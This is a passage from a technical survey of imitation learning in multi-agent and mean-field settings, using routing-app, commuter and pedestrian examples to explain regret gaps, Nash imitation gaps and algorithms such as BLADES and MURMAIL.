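At the start, both apps tell both drivers to take road 1. This leads to an ordinary route with no reward, which neither driver can leave later. They avoid it only if A takes road 2 and B takes road 1, which brings them to a junction that does not appear in the recordings. If they make the same choices again there, they reach a fast road. Any other choices lead to the ordinary route. The first two steps give no reward, and each later step on the fast road gives a reward of 1, for a total of *T* − 2 in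 a game of *T* steps.

| | Old app | New app |
|---|---|---|
| Advice at the start | Both take road 1 | Both take road 1 |
| Advice at the unrecorded junction | Both take road 3 | Both take road 1 |
| Reward if both obey | 0 | 0 |
| Reward if A takes road 2 both times | 0 | *T* − 2 |

Under the old app, A gains nothing by ignoring the recommended route, because B takes road 3 at the unrecorded junction and both return to the ordinary route. Under the new app, B takes road 1 there, and A gains by ignoring the recommendation. In a game of 100 steps, the new app's regret is 98 and the old app's is zero. More recordings would not help, because drivers who obey the old app never reach that junction.

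The example shows that the new app's advice is unstable, but not that anyone suffers from it, since both drivers would be better off if A ignored the advice. A developer with a map could also have avoided the problem. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) points out that a learner who knows the transition rules can see that road 3 always leads back to familiar ground, and can recommend it. The paper's own construction has neither limitation.

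### MALICE and BLADES

To control the regret gap, the learner needs to know what the demonstrator would recommend after a user deviates from a recommendation. Tang and colleagues consider two ways the learner could find out, either from recordings that already include every state or by querying the demonstrator.

They also assume that mistakes can be repaired. Their bounds use the same *u* as DAgger's, which is the largest loss one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. Here, though, that limit must hold even while one driver keeps ignoring the app's recommendations.

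Suppose the old app spends at least a share β of its time in every state. Plain cloning with an error rate of *e* then has a regret gap of at most a constant times *uTe*/β. With *u* = 1, *T* = 1,000, *e* = 0.0001 and β = 0.001, *uTe*/β is 100, while *uTe* alone is 0.1. In practice β would be far smaller, because it cannot exceed 1 divided by the number of states, and twenty cars that can each be on any of ten roads already have $10^{20}$ arrangements.

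Practice in the environment doesn't remove the β from the bound on the regret gap. A learner can try out its own advice and adjust it until its occupancy matches the demonstrator's. This avoids compounding errors when every driver obeys, but the learner practises only with obedient drivers, so its bound is no better than behavioural cloning's.

MALICE (Multi-agent Aggregation of Losses to Imitate Cached Experts) extends ALICE, the method that reweights recordings to suit the states a learner visits. One round works as follows:

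1. For each driver and each possible departure, run the current app in a simulator while that driver departs and the others obey. Record how often each state comes up.
2. Divide these frequencies by the old app's frequencies to get a weight for each recorded state.
3. For each departure, compute the weighted rate at which the new app disagrees with the recorded advice, and take the highest of these rates as the round's loss.
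4. Choose the app that does best on the losses from all rounds so far.

If a driver who departs from the suggested route often reaches a junction that rarely appears in the old app's recordings, the recordings from that junction get a very large weight, so the estimate depends on very few examples.

BLADES (Bend Learner, Aggregate Datasets of Expert Suggestions) extends DAgger in the same way. It also runs the current app under every departure, but it asks the demonstrator for advice in each state that comes up, so it needs no weights and no coverage. With *d* for the frequency of states, $\hat\pi$ for the current app and ℓ(*s*, π) for π's disagreement with the demonstrator in state *s*, the two losses are

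$$\ell_{\text{MALICE}}=\max_{i,\varphi}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_D}}\!\left[\frac{d_{\hat\pi,\varphi}(s)}{d_{\pi_D}(s)}\,\ell(s,\pi)\right],\qquad \ell_{\text{BLADES}}=\max_{i,\varphi}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\hat\pi,\varphi}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big]$$

These are the same quantity when the recordings cover every state. MALICE estimates it from old data, and BLADES estimates it from new answers. If either method reduces it to *e*′ on the states that the final app produces, the regret gap is at most a constant times *uTe*′.

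The proof applies DAgger's argument once for each departure. For a fixed departure by Ana, the demonstrator is the old app plus departing Ana, and the imitator is the new app plus departing Ana. The two disagree at a rate of at most *e*′ in the states that the imitator reaches, so their values differ by at most about *uTe*′. Ordinary training ignores this difference. Obedience counts as a departure that changes nothing, so the same argument bounds the loss when everyone obeys. Tang and colleagues also give examples in which the regret gap is as large as the bound, up to a constant.

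The routing app suits BLADES unusually well because its demonstrator is a program, the old version of the app. If that version still runs, it can answer any number of queries, unlike a human traffic controller.

The number of departures is a greater obstacle for both methods. With only ten states and three roads, a departure specifies a choice for each of 30 combinations of state and recommendation, so there are $3^{30}$, or about 200 trillion, possible departures. Freihaut and colleagues therefore describe the computation required by both methods as exponential in the number of states. Tang and colleagues report no experiments and leave practical versions to future work. The definitions allow a developer to choose a shorter list of departures, such as avoiding tolls or always taking the motorway, but the guarantee then covers only those.

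### Copying an equilibrium between rivals

In many groups, no app coordinates the agents, and each acts independently. The Nash gap measures how far a set of learned policies is from a Nash equilibrium, where no agent would gain by changing only its own policy.

Freihaut and colleagues study games between two players in which one player's gain is the other's loss, such as two taxi firms competing for the same passengers. A learner sees recordings of both firms at a Nash equilibrium and has to produce a policy for each. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a reward *t* steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value, so the game has an effective length of 1/(1 − γ). If μ and ν are the learned policies, and μ\* and ν\* are the best replies to ν and μ, the Nash gap is

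$$V^{\mu^*,\nu}-V^{\mu,\nu^*}$$

where *V* is the first firm's value. This adds up what each firm could gain by exploiting the other's learned policy.

Under their bound, cloning's Nash gap is at most proportional to *C*/√*N* for *N* recordings. The coefficient *C* is the sum of two factors, one for each firm. To compute a firm's factor, they take its best reply to the other firm's learned policy, but have it play that reply against the real demonstrator. The factor is the largest ratio, across all states, of a state's frequency in that play to its frequency in the recordings. The recordings therefore don't have to cover every state, only those that a best reply would visit. But if they lack even one of those states, *C* is infinite and the bound is useless.

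A learner can't avoid this by using the recordings more cleverly. In the game that Freihaut and colleagues construct, the demonstrators always follow a safe path, and any other opening leads to a state that the recordings don't include. In that state, each player has one safe action. If a player picks any other, the opponent can choose a reply that makes that player lose 1 at every later step. The safe action differs between versions of the game, so the learner has to guess, and with three actions it guesses wrong two times in three. Knowing the transition rules doesn't help, because each pair of actions leads to a different new state and none of these states appears in the recordings. For every learner that relies on recordings alone, some version of the game produces a Nash gap of at least 1/(1 − γ), even with unlimited recordings and known transition rules.

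Unlike the two drivers' fast road, this failure has a victim. One firm's profitable departure is the other firm's loss.

### What queries buy, and what they cost

With access to the demonstrators, the learner can reach an approximate equilibrium in any such game with finitely many states, without looping over every departure. Freihaut and colleagues give two algorithms. MAIL-BRO assumes that an outside program, a best-response oracle, can compute the best reply to any policy. In each round:

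1. The oracle computes the best reply to each player's current policy.
2. The learner plays each policy against that reply and picks a state from the game that results.
3. The demonstrator gives the action that he or she would take there.
4. The learner shifts some probability in that state towards the demonstrator's action.

A best reply depends on the rewards, so the oracle is a strong assumption when nobody has written the rewards down. MURMAIL (Maximum Uncertainty Response Multi-Agent Imitation Learning) replaces it with an opponent trained to reach the states where the learned policy differs most from the demonstrator's. Asking the demonstrator twice in the same state is enough to estimate this difference without bias. If the learned policy is close to the demonstrator's even in the states this opponent finds, a real rival cannot find a much worse weakness.

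The table gives the amount of data that guarantees a Nash gap of about ε, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. *S* is the number of states, and *A* is the larger of the two players' action counts.

| Method | Recordings or queries | Increase needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | $C^2SA/\big((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2\big)$ | 4 times |
| MAIL-BRO | $SA^2/\big((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^4\big)$ | 16 times |
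| MURMAIL | $S^4A^5/\big((1-\gamma)^{12}\varepsilon^8\big)$ | 256 times |

For ten states, three actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the expression is 900,000 for MAIL-BRO and about $2.4\times10^{18}$ for MURMAIL. These are worst-case guarantees, and MURMAIL needed far less in practice. Freihaut and colleagues tested it on a seven-state version of their game and averaged the results of 1,000 runs. When the demonstrators always took the safe path, cloning failed however many recordings it had, while MURMAIL reduced the Nash gap. In another equilibrium, where the demonstrators took the other opening half the time, *C* was small and cloning learned faster than MURMAIL. Cloning was also faster in a random ten-state game where play could start anywhere.

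So queries are worthwhile mainly when the demonstrators are predictable. A few recordings from off the usual path can replace them with less effort, if someone can arrange the recordings. Freihaut and colleagues also suggest cloning first and then running MURMAIL, which would concentrate the queries on unfamiliar states.

A learner may not need to see every state if it can recognise that a new one resembles an old one. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes each state and action by a list of features, and assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in them. Its version of *C* compares features instead of states, so it can stay finite when a best reply visits new states. The features must still distinguish whatever matters. If every state had the same features, *C* would take its lowest value, but the learner could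 not represent a sensible policy. The paper also gives an interactive algorithm for which the amount of data needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states. A neural-network version clearly outperformed cloning at noughts and crosses and Connect4.

### When an exact match is enough

Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, ask what a given imitation error implies about the Nash gap, for any number of players. The Nash gap is zero if the learned policies produce each state-action pair exactly as often as the demonstrators do and the demonstrators visit every state. Dividing the frequency of a state-action pair by the frequency of the state gives the probability of the action in that state, so the learned policies match the demonstrators' in every state the demonstrators visit, which here means all of them.

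Both conditions are necessary. Without full coverage, a version of the two-driver game produces a Nash gap proportional to 1/(1 − γ). Matching only the states, as a developer might with traffic counts but no record of the advice, also fails. Bergerault and colleagues give a game with three states in which two players earn an average of 2/3 per step by always choosing the same action. If they always choose different actions, they visit each state as often as before but lose 1 at every step. With γ = 0.9, the Nash gap is at least 16.7 out of a possible 20.

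In practice no match is exact. Let ε be the cloning error, the average difference between the learned and demonstrated action probabilities in the demonstrators' states, for the player with the largest error. The value gap of *n* players is at most *n*ε/(1 − γ)². No such bound holds for the Nash gap, even when the demonstrators visit every state. A mistake in a state the demonstrators rarely visit hardly affects ε, but it can completely change another player's best reply, and that player may then go there on purpose.

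Bergerault and colleagues therefore measure how strongly best replies react to errors. Let δ(ε) be the furthest that any player's best reply can move from the demonstrated policy when the other players' policies are off by ε. It ranges from 0, for no change, to 2, for a completely different policy. Then

$$\text{Nash gap}\;\le\;\frac{2n\varepsilon+\delta(\varepsilon)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

If each demonstrator has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do, δ is zero and the Nash gap is at most 2*n*ε/(1 − γ)². The recordings then do not need to cover every state. With two players, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.4. With 100 players and the same γ and ε, it is 20, which is too large to be informative.

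Dominant strategies are rare in traffic, because the best road usually depends on where the other cars are. Without a dominant strategy, someone has to find δ for the game in question. Bergerault and colleagues also prove that, even when the whole game is known, computing the smallest Nash gap consistent with a given matching error is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which no efficient general method is known.

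They estimated δ in a game of tag on a two-by-three grid by adding noise to a computed equilibrium. Both δ and the Nash gap tended to rise with the cloning error, and the bound held, though it was not tight. They also varied how much the players' objectives encouraged randomness. More randomness tended to lower δ, since players who spread their choices over several good actions do not switch abruptly when one becomes slightly better. Researchers often assume this kind of randomness when modeling people who don't always choose the best option. The assumption makes the bound tighter, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the Nash gap in a particular game.

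### Inattentive and partly strategic drivers

Ana could exploit the app as fully as these definitions allow only if she knew where the other cars were and how the app would respond to each wrong turn. Few commuters know this. A delivery company with its own routing software might be able to work it out by trying many deviations from the app's advice and keeping the ones that help it. Worst-case regret is a reasonable standard for that company and for rivals like the taxi firms, but probably too strict for most commuters. Tang and colleagues accept that the value gap is a reasonable objective when everyone follows the advice, and ordinary cloning can reduce it in that case.

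Many drivers fall in between. Suppose people leave the recommended route only if they expect to save at least five minutes. They would then follow the routes of any app with a regret below five minutes. In Ana's case, the old app, with a regret of 2 minutes, would meet this standard, and the new one, with a regret of 10 minutes, would not. To apply the standard, the developer must estimate how much time people need to save before they ignore the app, which could be done using records of when users ignored it.

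Inattention is a different problem, which regret does not measure. Suppose Ben misses a turn on one trip in 50. The old app gets him back on course, adding 3 minutes to the trip. The new one has no recordings from that street and sends him towards a closed bridge, which adds 25. Neither version's regret changes, because regret counts only departures that benefit the driver, and Ben gains nothing from missing the turn. But the new app makes his average journey 0.44 minutes longer than the old one does. Regret also excludes any delay his mistake causes other drivers.

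A better measure for such drivers would average over the departures that people actually make. If *q* is the distribution of these departures, the loss to the worst-affected driver *j* is

$$\max_j\;\mathbb{E}_{\varphi\sim q}\big[V_j(\pi_D,\varphi)-V_j(\pi_I,\varphi)\big]$$

This is the difference that ordinary training leaves uncontrolled, except that its sign is reversed and it involves a realistic mix of departures instead of the worst one. The BLADES approach still applies. Its proof bounds the difference between the two apps in both directions, so it covers missed turns if they are on the list of departures, and it covers other drivers if *u* also limits how much they can lose. The developer could run the old app in a simulator with drivers who miss turns, avoid tolls or follow a favourite shortcut, and record its advice. The simulator would need to cover a few dozen kinds of departure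 instead of trillions.

Choosing *q* would require data on real drivers, and none of these papers has any. Their experiments use small games with computed equilibria. As with simulated traffic, drivers may also change the habits they had under the old app once they notice that the new one behaves differently.

All of these guarantees also assume that only one driver departs from the app's advice at a time. If a rumour about roadworks leads a fifth of the drivers to ignore the app on the same morning, the traffic may reach states that no single driver could cause. A low regret is then no evidence of how good the advice will be. BLADES could in principle include group departures, but even 20 drivers can form about a million different groups.

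## A policy copied by a whole population

Suppose 10,000 commuters drive into a city each morning, by either the motorway or a back road. The back road always takes 32 minutes. The motorway takes 20 + 20*x* minutes, where *x* is the share of commuters who use it. If each driver picks the motorway with probability 0.6, the motorway also takes 32 minutes, and nobody would gain by switching.

An imitator learns from recordings of these drivers, but picks the motorway with probability 0.7. If one driver adopts this policy, the motorway takes at most 0.002 minutes longer, and that driver's journey still takes 32 minutes on average. If all 10,000 adopt it, the motorway takes 34 minutes and the average journey 33.4. A driver who then always took the back road would save 1.4 minutes on average. A trial with a single car would not reveal these longer journeys.

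### One agent and the crowd

A mean-field game is a model with so many similar agents that no single one affects the rest. With the routing app, Ana's wrong turn could change the advice that other drivers received. In a mean-field game only the crowd as a whole matters, and the model describes it by a distribution $\rho_t$, the share of agents in each state at step *t*. Both the reward $r(s,a,\rho_t)$ and the transition rules $P(s'\mid s,a,\rho_t)$ may depend on this distribution. If everyone uses policy π, the crowd evolves as

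$$\rho_{t+1}(s')=\sum_{s,a}\rho_t(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,\rho_t)$$

If one agent uses π while everyone else uses π′, the same formula gives that agent's probability of being in each state, except that the distribution inside *P* is the one that π′ produces. $V^{\pi}_{\pi'}$ is that agent's expected total reward, where the upper index is the agent's policy and the lower index is everyone else's.

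Ramponi, Kolev and colleagues (2023), in *On Imitation in Mean-field Games*, point out that earlier work had studied one learner in a crowd that stays at the demonstrators' equilibrium. They propose judging the imitator in a crowd of imitators, by the most that one agent could gain there by acting differently:

$$\text{Nash imitation gap}=\max_{\pi'}V^{\pi'}_{\pi_I}-V^{\pi_I}_{\pi_I}$$

In the commuting example this is 1.4 minutes. If the gap is zero, the imitator's policy is itself an equilibrium.

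This standard makes sense only if the demonstrators are at an equilibrium. The average journey is shortest, at 30.2 minutes, when 30 per cent of commuters use the motorway, which then takes 26 minutes. A perfect copy of drivers who had agreed to do this would have a Nash imitation gap of 4.2 minutes, because any one driver could cut their average journey to 26 minutes by always taking the motorway. *Inverse reinforcement learning for indefinite mean-field social optimization with multiplicative noise* (2026) is about inferring the shared objective of cooperative populations like this one from demonstrations.

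Mean-field control is the problem of finding the policy that works best when everyone uses it. Its solution corresponds to performative optimality, while an equilibrium corresponds to performative stability.

### How an error comes back through the crowd

Let ε again be the cloning error, now measured at the step where it is largest. The distance between two probability distributions is the sum of their absolute differences, so it ranges from 0 to 2. Let $L_r$ and $L_P$ be upper bounds on how strongly the rewards and the transition rules respond to a change in the crowd, and let $r_{\max}$ be the largest possible reward per step in the demonstrators' crowd.

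If only the rewards depend on the crowd, as when other drivers make a road unpleasant without changing where it leads, $L_P$ is zero. Ramponi and colleagues prove that the Nash imitation gap is then at most $T^2(2L_r+r_{\max})\varepsilon$ over *T* steps. This is the usual quadratic bound for a single agent, with a modest addition for crowding. Matching the demonstrators' occupancy measure instead of their actions makes the bound linear in *T*, as it does for a single agent.

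The situation changes when the crowd also affects the transition rules, as when heavy traffic stops a driver from reaching the next junction. Let $g_t$ be the distance between the imitators' crowd and the demonstrators' crowd at step *t*. At the next step it has up to three parts. The existing difference carries over, the imitators' wrong actions add up to ε, and the altered crowd changes the transition rules for everyone, which adds up to $L_Pg_t$. So

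$$g_{t+1}\le(1+L_P)\,g_t+\varepsilon\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad g_t\le\varepsilon\,\frac{(1+L_P)^t-1}{L_P}$$

With ε = 0.01 and $L_P$ = 0.1, the limit on the difference is 0.16 after ten steps, compared with 0.10 if the transition rules ignored the crowd. After 32 steps it exceeds 2, the largest distance possible, and no longer rules anything out. The resulting bound on the Nash imitation gap is

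$$\left(\frac{2(L_r+r_{\max})}{L_P^2}(1+L_P)^T+r_{\max}T^2\right)\varepsilon$$

Matching the occupancy measure does not remove the exponential term if the learner practises in a population of demonstrators. Such a learner finds out how one imitator would fare among demonstrators, rather than how imitators would fare if the whole population copied the policy.

### A traffic jam as a test case

Ramponi and colleagues say that no lower bound was known and that they can't claim their upper bound is tight, so it may be too pessimistic. Instead, they give a numerical example, a game with two states that can be described as a traffic jam. Every driver starts out moving, and each minute either goes straight on or takes a wrong turn. A driver who takes a wrong turn is stuck for the rest of the game, losing 1 point per minute. A driver who goes straight on can also get stuck, with probability *L* times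 the share of drivers already stuck. The demonstrators always go straight on, so none of them ever gets stuck.

Suppose the imitator takes the wrong turn with probability 0.001 each minute, *L* is 0.5, and the game lasts 25 minutes. If everyone uses the imitator, 11 per cent of drivers are stuck after ten minutes, and almost all are stuck by the end. The wrong turns alone would have trapped only 1 per cent in the first ten minutes.

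| Quantity | Minutes stuck |
|---|---|
| Expected loss of one imitator among demonstrators | 0.30 |
| Expected loss of each driver when everyone uses the imitator | 10.1 |
| Most that one driver could save in the imitators' crowd | 0.11 |

Imperfect copying accounts for 0.3 of the 10.1 minutes lost, and the environment's adaptation to the copy accounts for the other 9.8. Partial adoption mostly delays the problem. If one driver in ten uses the imitator, the jam still grows by about half each minute while it is small, and it reaches any given size about six minutes later than if every driver did.

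Ramponi and colleagues ran this game for up to 100 steps, with *L* between 0.01 and 0.5. They report that, as *L* increased, the gap relative to the cloning error grew exponentially with the length of the game. Matching the occupancy in the demonstrators' crowd had the same weakness. But what they plot as the Nash imitation gap is the crowd's loss, which is 10.1 in the example. By their definition the gap is 0.11, because a driver who never takes the wrong turn still drives among the stuck cars. In this game the gap can't exceed 0.001 × *T*(*T* − 1)/2, which is quadratic. The experiment therefore shows that the crowd's loss can grow exponentially, but not that one driver's gain from leaving the policy can.

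The low gap also shows a weakness in the measure. A policy can leave every driver stuck in traffic and still be close to an equilibrium, because no driver can avoid the jam by changing only their own behavior. Anyone deciding whether a whole city should adopt a policy would also want to know the crowd's loss.

A small change to the game makes the Nash imitation gap itself grow exponentially. Suppose that each minute, any driver may claim compensation equal to the share of drivers who are stuck. The demonstrators never claim, because there is nothing to collect, and the imitator copies this perfectly. In the imitators' crowd, a driver who claimed every minute would collect 10.1 in total, so the gap is now about 10.2 with the same cloning error. Until the jam has trapped most drivers, the total collected grows by a factor of about 1 + *L* with every extra minute. The exponential growth in the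 cloning bound can therefore occur, although it has to stop once nearly everyone is stuck.

A theorem about a related problem suggests the same conclusion. In *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, Yardim, Goldman and He (2024) consider a finite number of players who all use a policy that is an exact equilibrium for an infinite population. In some games with *T* steps, one player can gain an amount proportional to *T* by switching to another policy, unless the number of players is at least of order $2^T$, which is about a billion for 30 steps. This error comes from approximating a finite population with an infinite one, not from imperfect copying.

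These are worst cases, and the actual error depends largely on whether a disturbance in the crowd grows or dies out. The upper bound of Yardim and colleagues is exponential only if the difference between two crowds can grow from one step to the next. By the same reasoning, if differences between crowds shrink by 10 per cent per step, the imitators' crowd never drifts further than 10ε from the demonstrators', however long the game lasts. Errors have much less time to build up in traffic that clears overnight than in a housing market.

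### Matching the demonstrators in the imitators' own crowd

Ramponi and colleagues propose comparing the demonstrators' occupancy measure with the one that arises when everybody uses the imitator. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$ be the largest distance between the two at any step. The Nash imitation gap is then at most

$$\big(3L_Pr_{\max}T^2+(2L_r+r_{\max})T\big)\,\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$$

The exponential term disappears because the learner measures how far the population has drifted instead of inferring it from errors in individual actions. The bound then only has to cover the drift's effect on a single agent, which accumulates at each step without compounding.

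An exact match leaves no gap. A single agent can't change how the population behaves, so an agent that departs from the imitator's policy gains only what it would have gained by the same departure among the demonstrators, which is nothing. With finitely many agents, an exact match can still leave a large gap, as in the two-driver routing game.

The table gives the number that multiplies the error in each bound, for 100 steps, $r_{\max}$ = 1 and rewards that ignore the crowd.

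| What the learner matches | Transition rules ignore the crowd | $L_P$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, in the demonstrators' states | 10,000 | 2.8 million |
| Occupancy, in the demonstrators' crowd | 100 | 276,000 |
| Occupancy, in the imitators' own crowd | 100 | 3,100 |

The rows measure different errors, so the last one is less of an improvement than it looks. In the traffic jam, the cloning error is 0.002 and the occupancy error in the demonstrators' crowd is 0.05, which both seem harmless, but the occupancy error in the imitators' own crowd is 1.99, almost the maximum. The new measure reveals the jam during training but does not improve the policy.

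To reduce this error, the learner could adapt adversarial imitation, in which a second program looks for differences between the imitator's behaviour and the demonstrators'. One round would go as follows:

1. Simulate a crowd in which everyone uses the current policy.
2. Find a reward function *f* that scores the demonstrators' states and actions as high as possible relative to the imitators'.
3. Change the policy to raise its own score under *f*, allowing for the way the crowd will change when everyone's policy changes.

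In symbols, the problem is

$$\min_{\pi}\max_f\Big[V^{\pi_D}_{\pi_D}(f)-V^{\pi}_{\pi}(f)\Big]$$

Step 3 needs mean-field control because the policy π appears in both positions of the last term. Ordinary reinforcement learning would hold the crowd fixed and improve only the policy in the superscript. In a crowd with few stuck cars, it would include only a wrong turn's effect on the driver who makes it, while mean-field control also includes the effect on the drivers whom that car will block.

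Solving the problem in rounds like these also assumes that the minimum and maximum can be swapped. Ramponi and colleagues could not establish this, because the set of occupancy measures a population can produce may not be convex when the transition rules depend on the population. They left a practical algorithm to later work, and in 2025 Freihaut and colleagues still described the algorithmic question as open.

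The method also requires running a crowd of imitators. Nobody can deploy a half-trained policy across a whole city, so in practice this requires a simulator that accurately models crowds different from the recorded one. If the demonstrators' traffic looks the same every day, their recordings contain no evidence about such crowds.

### Shocks that hit everyone

Real crowds vary, partly because of what economists call common noise, meaning events such as storms or price rises that affect everyone at once. *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (Lambrecht and Laurière, 2026) studies demonstrators who can see the crowd's distribution and respond to it. Suppose football traffic fills the motorway one morning in four. Commuters who can see this take the motorway with probability 0.2 on those mornings and 0.6 on the others. An imitator that sees only its own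 position learns the average, 0.5, which is too high on football mornings and too low on the others. An imitator that also sees the crowd can learn both responses.

They then consider separately what happens when one person adopts the policy and when everyone does. A single adopter loses at most $r_{\max}T^2\varepsilon$ compared with the demonstrators, even if a tiny change in the crowd can abruptly change the rewards or transition rules. The adopter faces the same crowd as the demonstrators did, so the environment in which the learner's errors were measured already includes that crowd's behaviour.

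When the whole population adopts the policy, the Nash imitation gap again has an exponential bound for cloning and a quadratic bound for matching occupancy in the imitators' own crowd. The growth factor in the exponential bound is now $1+L_P+L_E$, where $L_E$ limits how strongly a policy reacts to the crowd. Imitators respond to a crowd that other imitators' mistakes have altered, and their responses alter it again. The bound treats every reaction as making the error worse, but drivers who avoid a crowded road would often correct it, so a large $L_E$ does not necessarily mean a large gap.

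Lambrecht and Laurière tested both kinds of imitator in three simulated environments. In the first, agents choose between two crowded places. In the second, people on a beach want to be near a bar but away from each other, and the bar loses its appeal once more than 10 per cent of them are there. In the third, people want to gather near one of two night clubs. Random events move part of the crowd in all three. They tried 25 combinations of settings in each environment and ran each combination five times.

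The imitator that could see the crowd did better throughout, though its advantage in matching the demonstrators' reward was less clear in the night-club setting. A less clear advantage is plausible there because matching reward is also the easier goal in theory. Both imitators learned from actions taken in the demonstrators' crowd, so the experiments show the value of seeing the crowd but not whether training in the imitators' own crowd would have reduced the gap further.

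### Shared advice and London traffic

An ordinary mean-field equilibrium can't describe drivers who follow the same app, because their choices aren't independent. *Mean Field Correlated Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) lets a shared signal influence everyone's recommendations. Each driver sees only their own recommendation and has to infer the signal from it.

Suppose the commuters' app sends 70 per cent of drivers to the motorway on one signal and 50 per cent on another, with the two signals equally likely. A driver told to take the motorway can work out that the probability of the 70 per cent signal is 0.35/0.60, or 58 per cent. The expected journey on the motorway is then 32.3 minutes, so the back road would be better. The advice is an equilibrium only if no driver has a reason to switch roads after working this sort of thing out.

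Their method learns both the recommendations and how often each signal occurs. It trains the policy against a network that tries to tell imitators from demonstrators, and it takes the imitators' data from a crowd of imitators, as Ramponi and colleagues recommended. It then improves the policy in small steps with a standard reinforcement learning method instead of solving a full mean-field control problem. With no discounting, the bound on what one agent could gain by departing is

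$$2\,(3L_r+L_PTr_{\max}+r_{\max})\sqrt{2\varepsilon_dT}$$

where $\varepsilon_d$ measures how well the best such network can separate the two groups. This grows as $T^{1.5}$, more slowly than the quadratic bound, but the error now sits under a square root. Halving the bound requires an error four times smaller.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on Uber's records of journeys among six places in London. The score is the average log loss, so lower is better. The two comparison methods, MFIRL and MFAIRL, infer rewards on the assumption that drivers choose independently.

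| Place | Zhao and colleagues | MFIRL | MFAIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewisham | 0.74 | 12.3 | 8.9 |
| Hammersmith | 0.90 | 9.9 | 6.5 |
| Ealing | 1.09 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Redbridge | 0.05 | 11.7 | 4.5 |
| Enfield | 0.39 | 11.8 | 9.9 |
| Big Ben | 1.60 | 7.5 | 12.5 |

The differences are huge mostly because the comparison methods did so badly. Guessing uniformly among six destinations would score 1.79, and every score in the last two columns is far worse. A loss of 12.3 means that the model typically gave the actual choice a probability of about one in 200,000. The new method beats a uniform guess everywhere, though only narrowly at Big Ben. A table of how often people made each journey would have been a more demanding baseline.

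The test also measures how well the model predicts journeys that the demonstrators had already made. No driver followed the model's recommendations, so the test doesn't measure how London's traffic would change if every driver did.

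## An environment whose rules change with the deployed policy

If automated cars nearly always give way, pedestrians learn that they can step out in front of them. Unlike the commuters in the last section, pedestrians aren't copies of the imitator, and a developer may not know what they want or how they will react. The simplest model therefore treats pedestrians as part of an environment whose transition rules and rewards depend on the cars' policy.

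A trial can easily miss how the environment responds to a deployed policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) describes a hypothetical automated car that chooses a careful or an aggressive driving style at random each day. Other drivers can't tell which style it has chosen, so they behave the same either way, and careful driving looks better because it prevents accidents and takes only slightly longer. If a company then deploys many careful cars, other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and cut them off more often. The paper cites reports that drivers already bully timid automated cars.

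People can also notice when a policy changes. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that Waymo has tried to make its cars "confidently assertive", because overly passive cars become disruptive. One pedestrian saw a car accelerate as soon as he passed in front of it, and correctly guessed that Waymo had changed the programming. This anecdote doesn't show that pedestrians now cross differently.

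### Twenty crossings

Suppose a trip passes 20 crossings, with a pedestrian at each. If the pedestrian steps out, the car has to stop. If the pedestrian waits, a human driver gives way 10 per cent of the time, and a slightly more cautious imitator does so 20 per cent of the time. The car scores one point for each crossing it passes without stopping. When the drivers are human, 20 per cent of pedestrians step out, but once pedestrians are used to the imitator, 50 per cent do.

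| Who drives | Whom pedestrians are used to | Crossings passed without stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 14.4 |
| Imitator | Human | 12.8 |
| Imitator | Imitator | 8.0 |

The imitator falls short by 6.4 crossings in total, 1.6 because it copies imperfectly and 4.8 because the pedestrians adapt to it. A test of one new car in a city of human drivers would detect only the 1.6 lost to imperfect copying.

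### A two-part bound

The following bound is an original derivation, not a published theorem, although each step is standard. For a trip of *T* steps,

$$V^{\pi_D}_{\pi_D}-V^{\pi_I}_{\pi_I}\;\le\;\underbrace{V^{\pi_D}_{\pi_D}-V^{\pi_I}_{\pi_D}}_{\text{imperfect copying}}\;+\;\underbrace{T\left(\Delta_r+\tfrac12\,m\,\Delta_P\right)}_{\text{adaptation}}$$

Here $\Delta_r$ is the largest change in the reward for any state and action when the environment adapts to the imitator. $\Delta_P$ is the largest change in the probabilities of the next state, measured as a sum of absolute differences. The number *m* is the most that a different next state can change the imitator's later rewards under the old rules.

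The proof resembles DAgger's. We start with a trip in which the imitator drives under the old rules throughout, then switch its *T* steps to the new rules one at a time, starting with the first. Each switch changes one reward by at most $\Delta_r$. It also leads to a different next state with probability at most $\Delta_P/2$, and because the rest of the trip still follows the old rules, that difference reduces the remaining reward by at most *m*.

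At the crossings, the rewards don't change, and $\Delta_P$ is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The imitator's expected reward is 0.8 if the pedestrian waits and 0 if the pedestrian steps out, and neither outcome affects later crossings, so *m* is 0.8. The adaptation term is therefore 20 × ½ × 0.8 × 0.6 = 4.8, which equals the loss in the table. If one bad encounter could ruin the rest of the trip, *m* could be as large as *T*, and the bound would be quadratic in *T*.

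The usual guarantees for cloning or DAgger still apply to the first term. Bounding the second requires information about how the environment responds. If the changes in rules and rewards are at most proportional to the distance between the two policies, a close enough copy makes the second term small. But the distance has to account for whatever behavior people react to. Pedestrians, for example, may care most about what a car does when somebody steps out at the last moment. Recordings of ordinary driving contain few such moments, so an imitator can have a tiny cloning error and still handle them quite differently from the demonstrator.

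The nearest published result is a lemma in *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2026). It assumes a proportional response and compares a learner with the performatively optimal policy in the environment adapted to the learner. The bound above makes its comparison in the environment adapted to the demonstrator, because an imitator's recordings come from there.

### Responding to the policy or to who is driving

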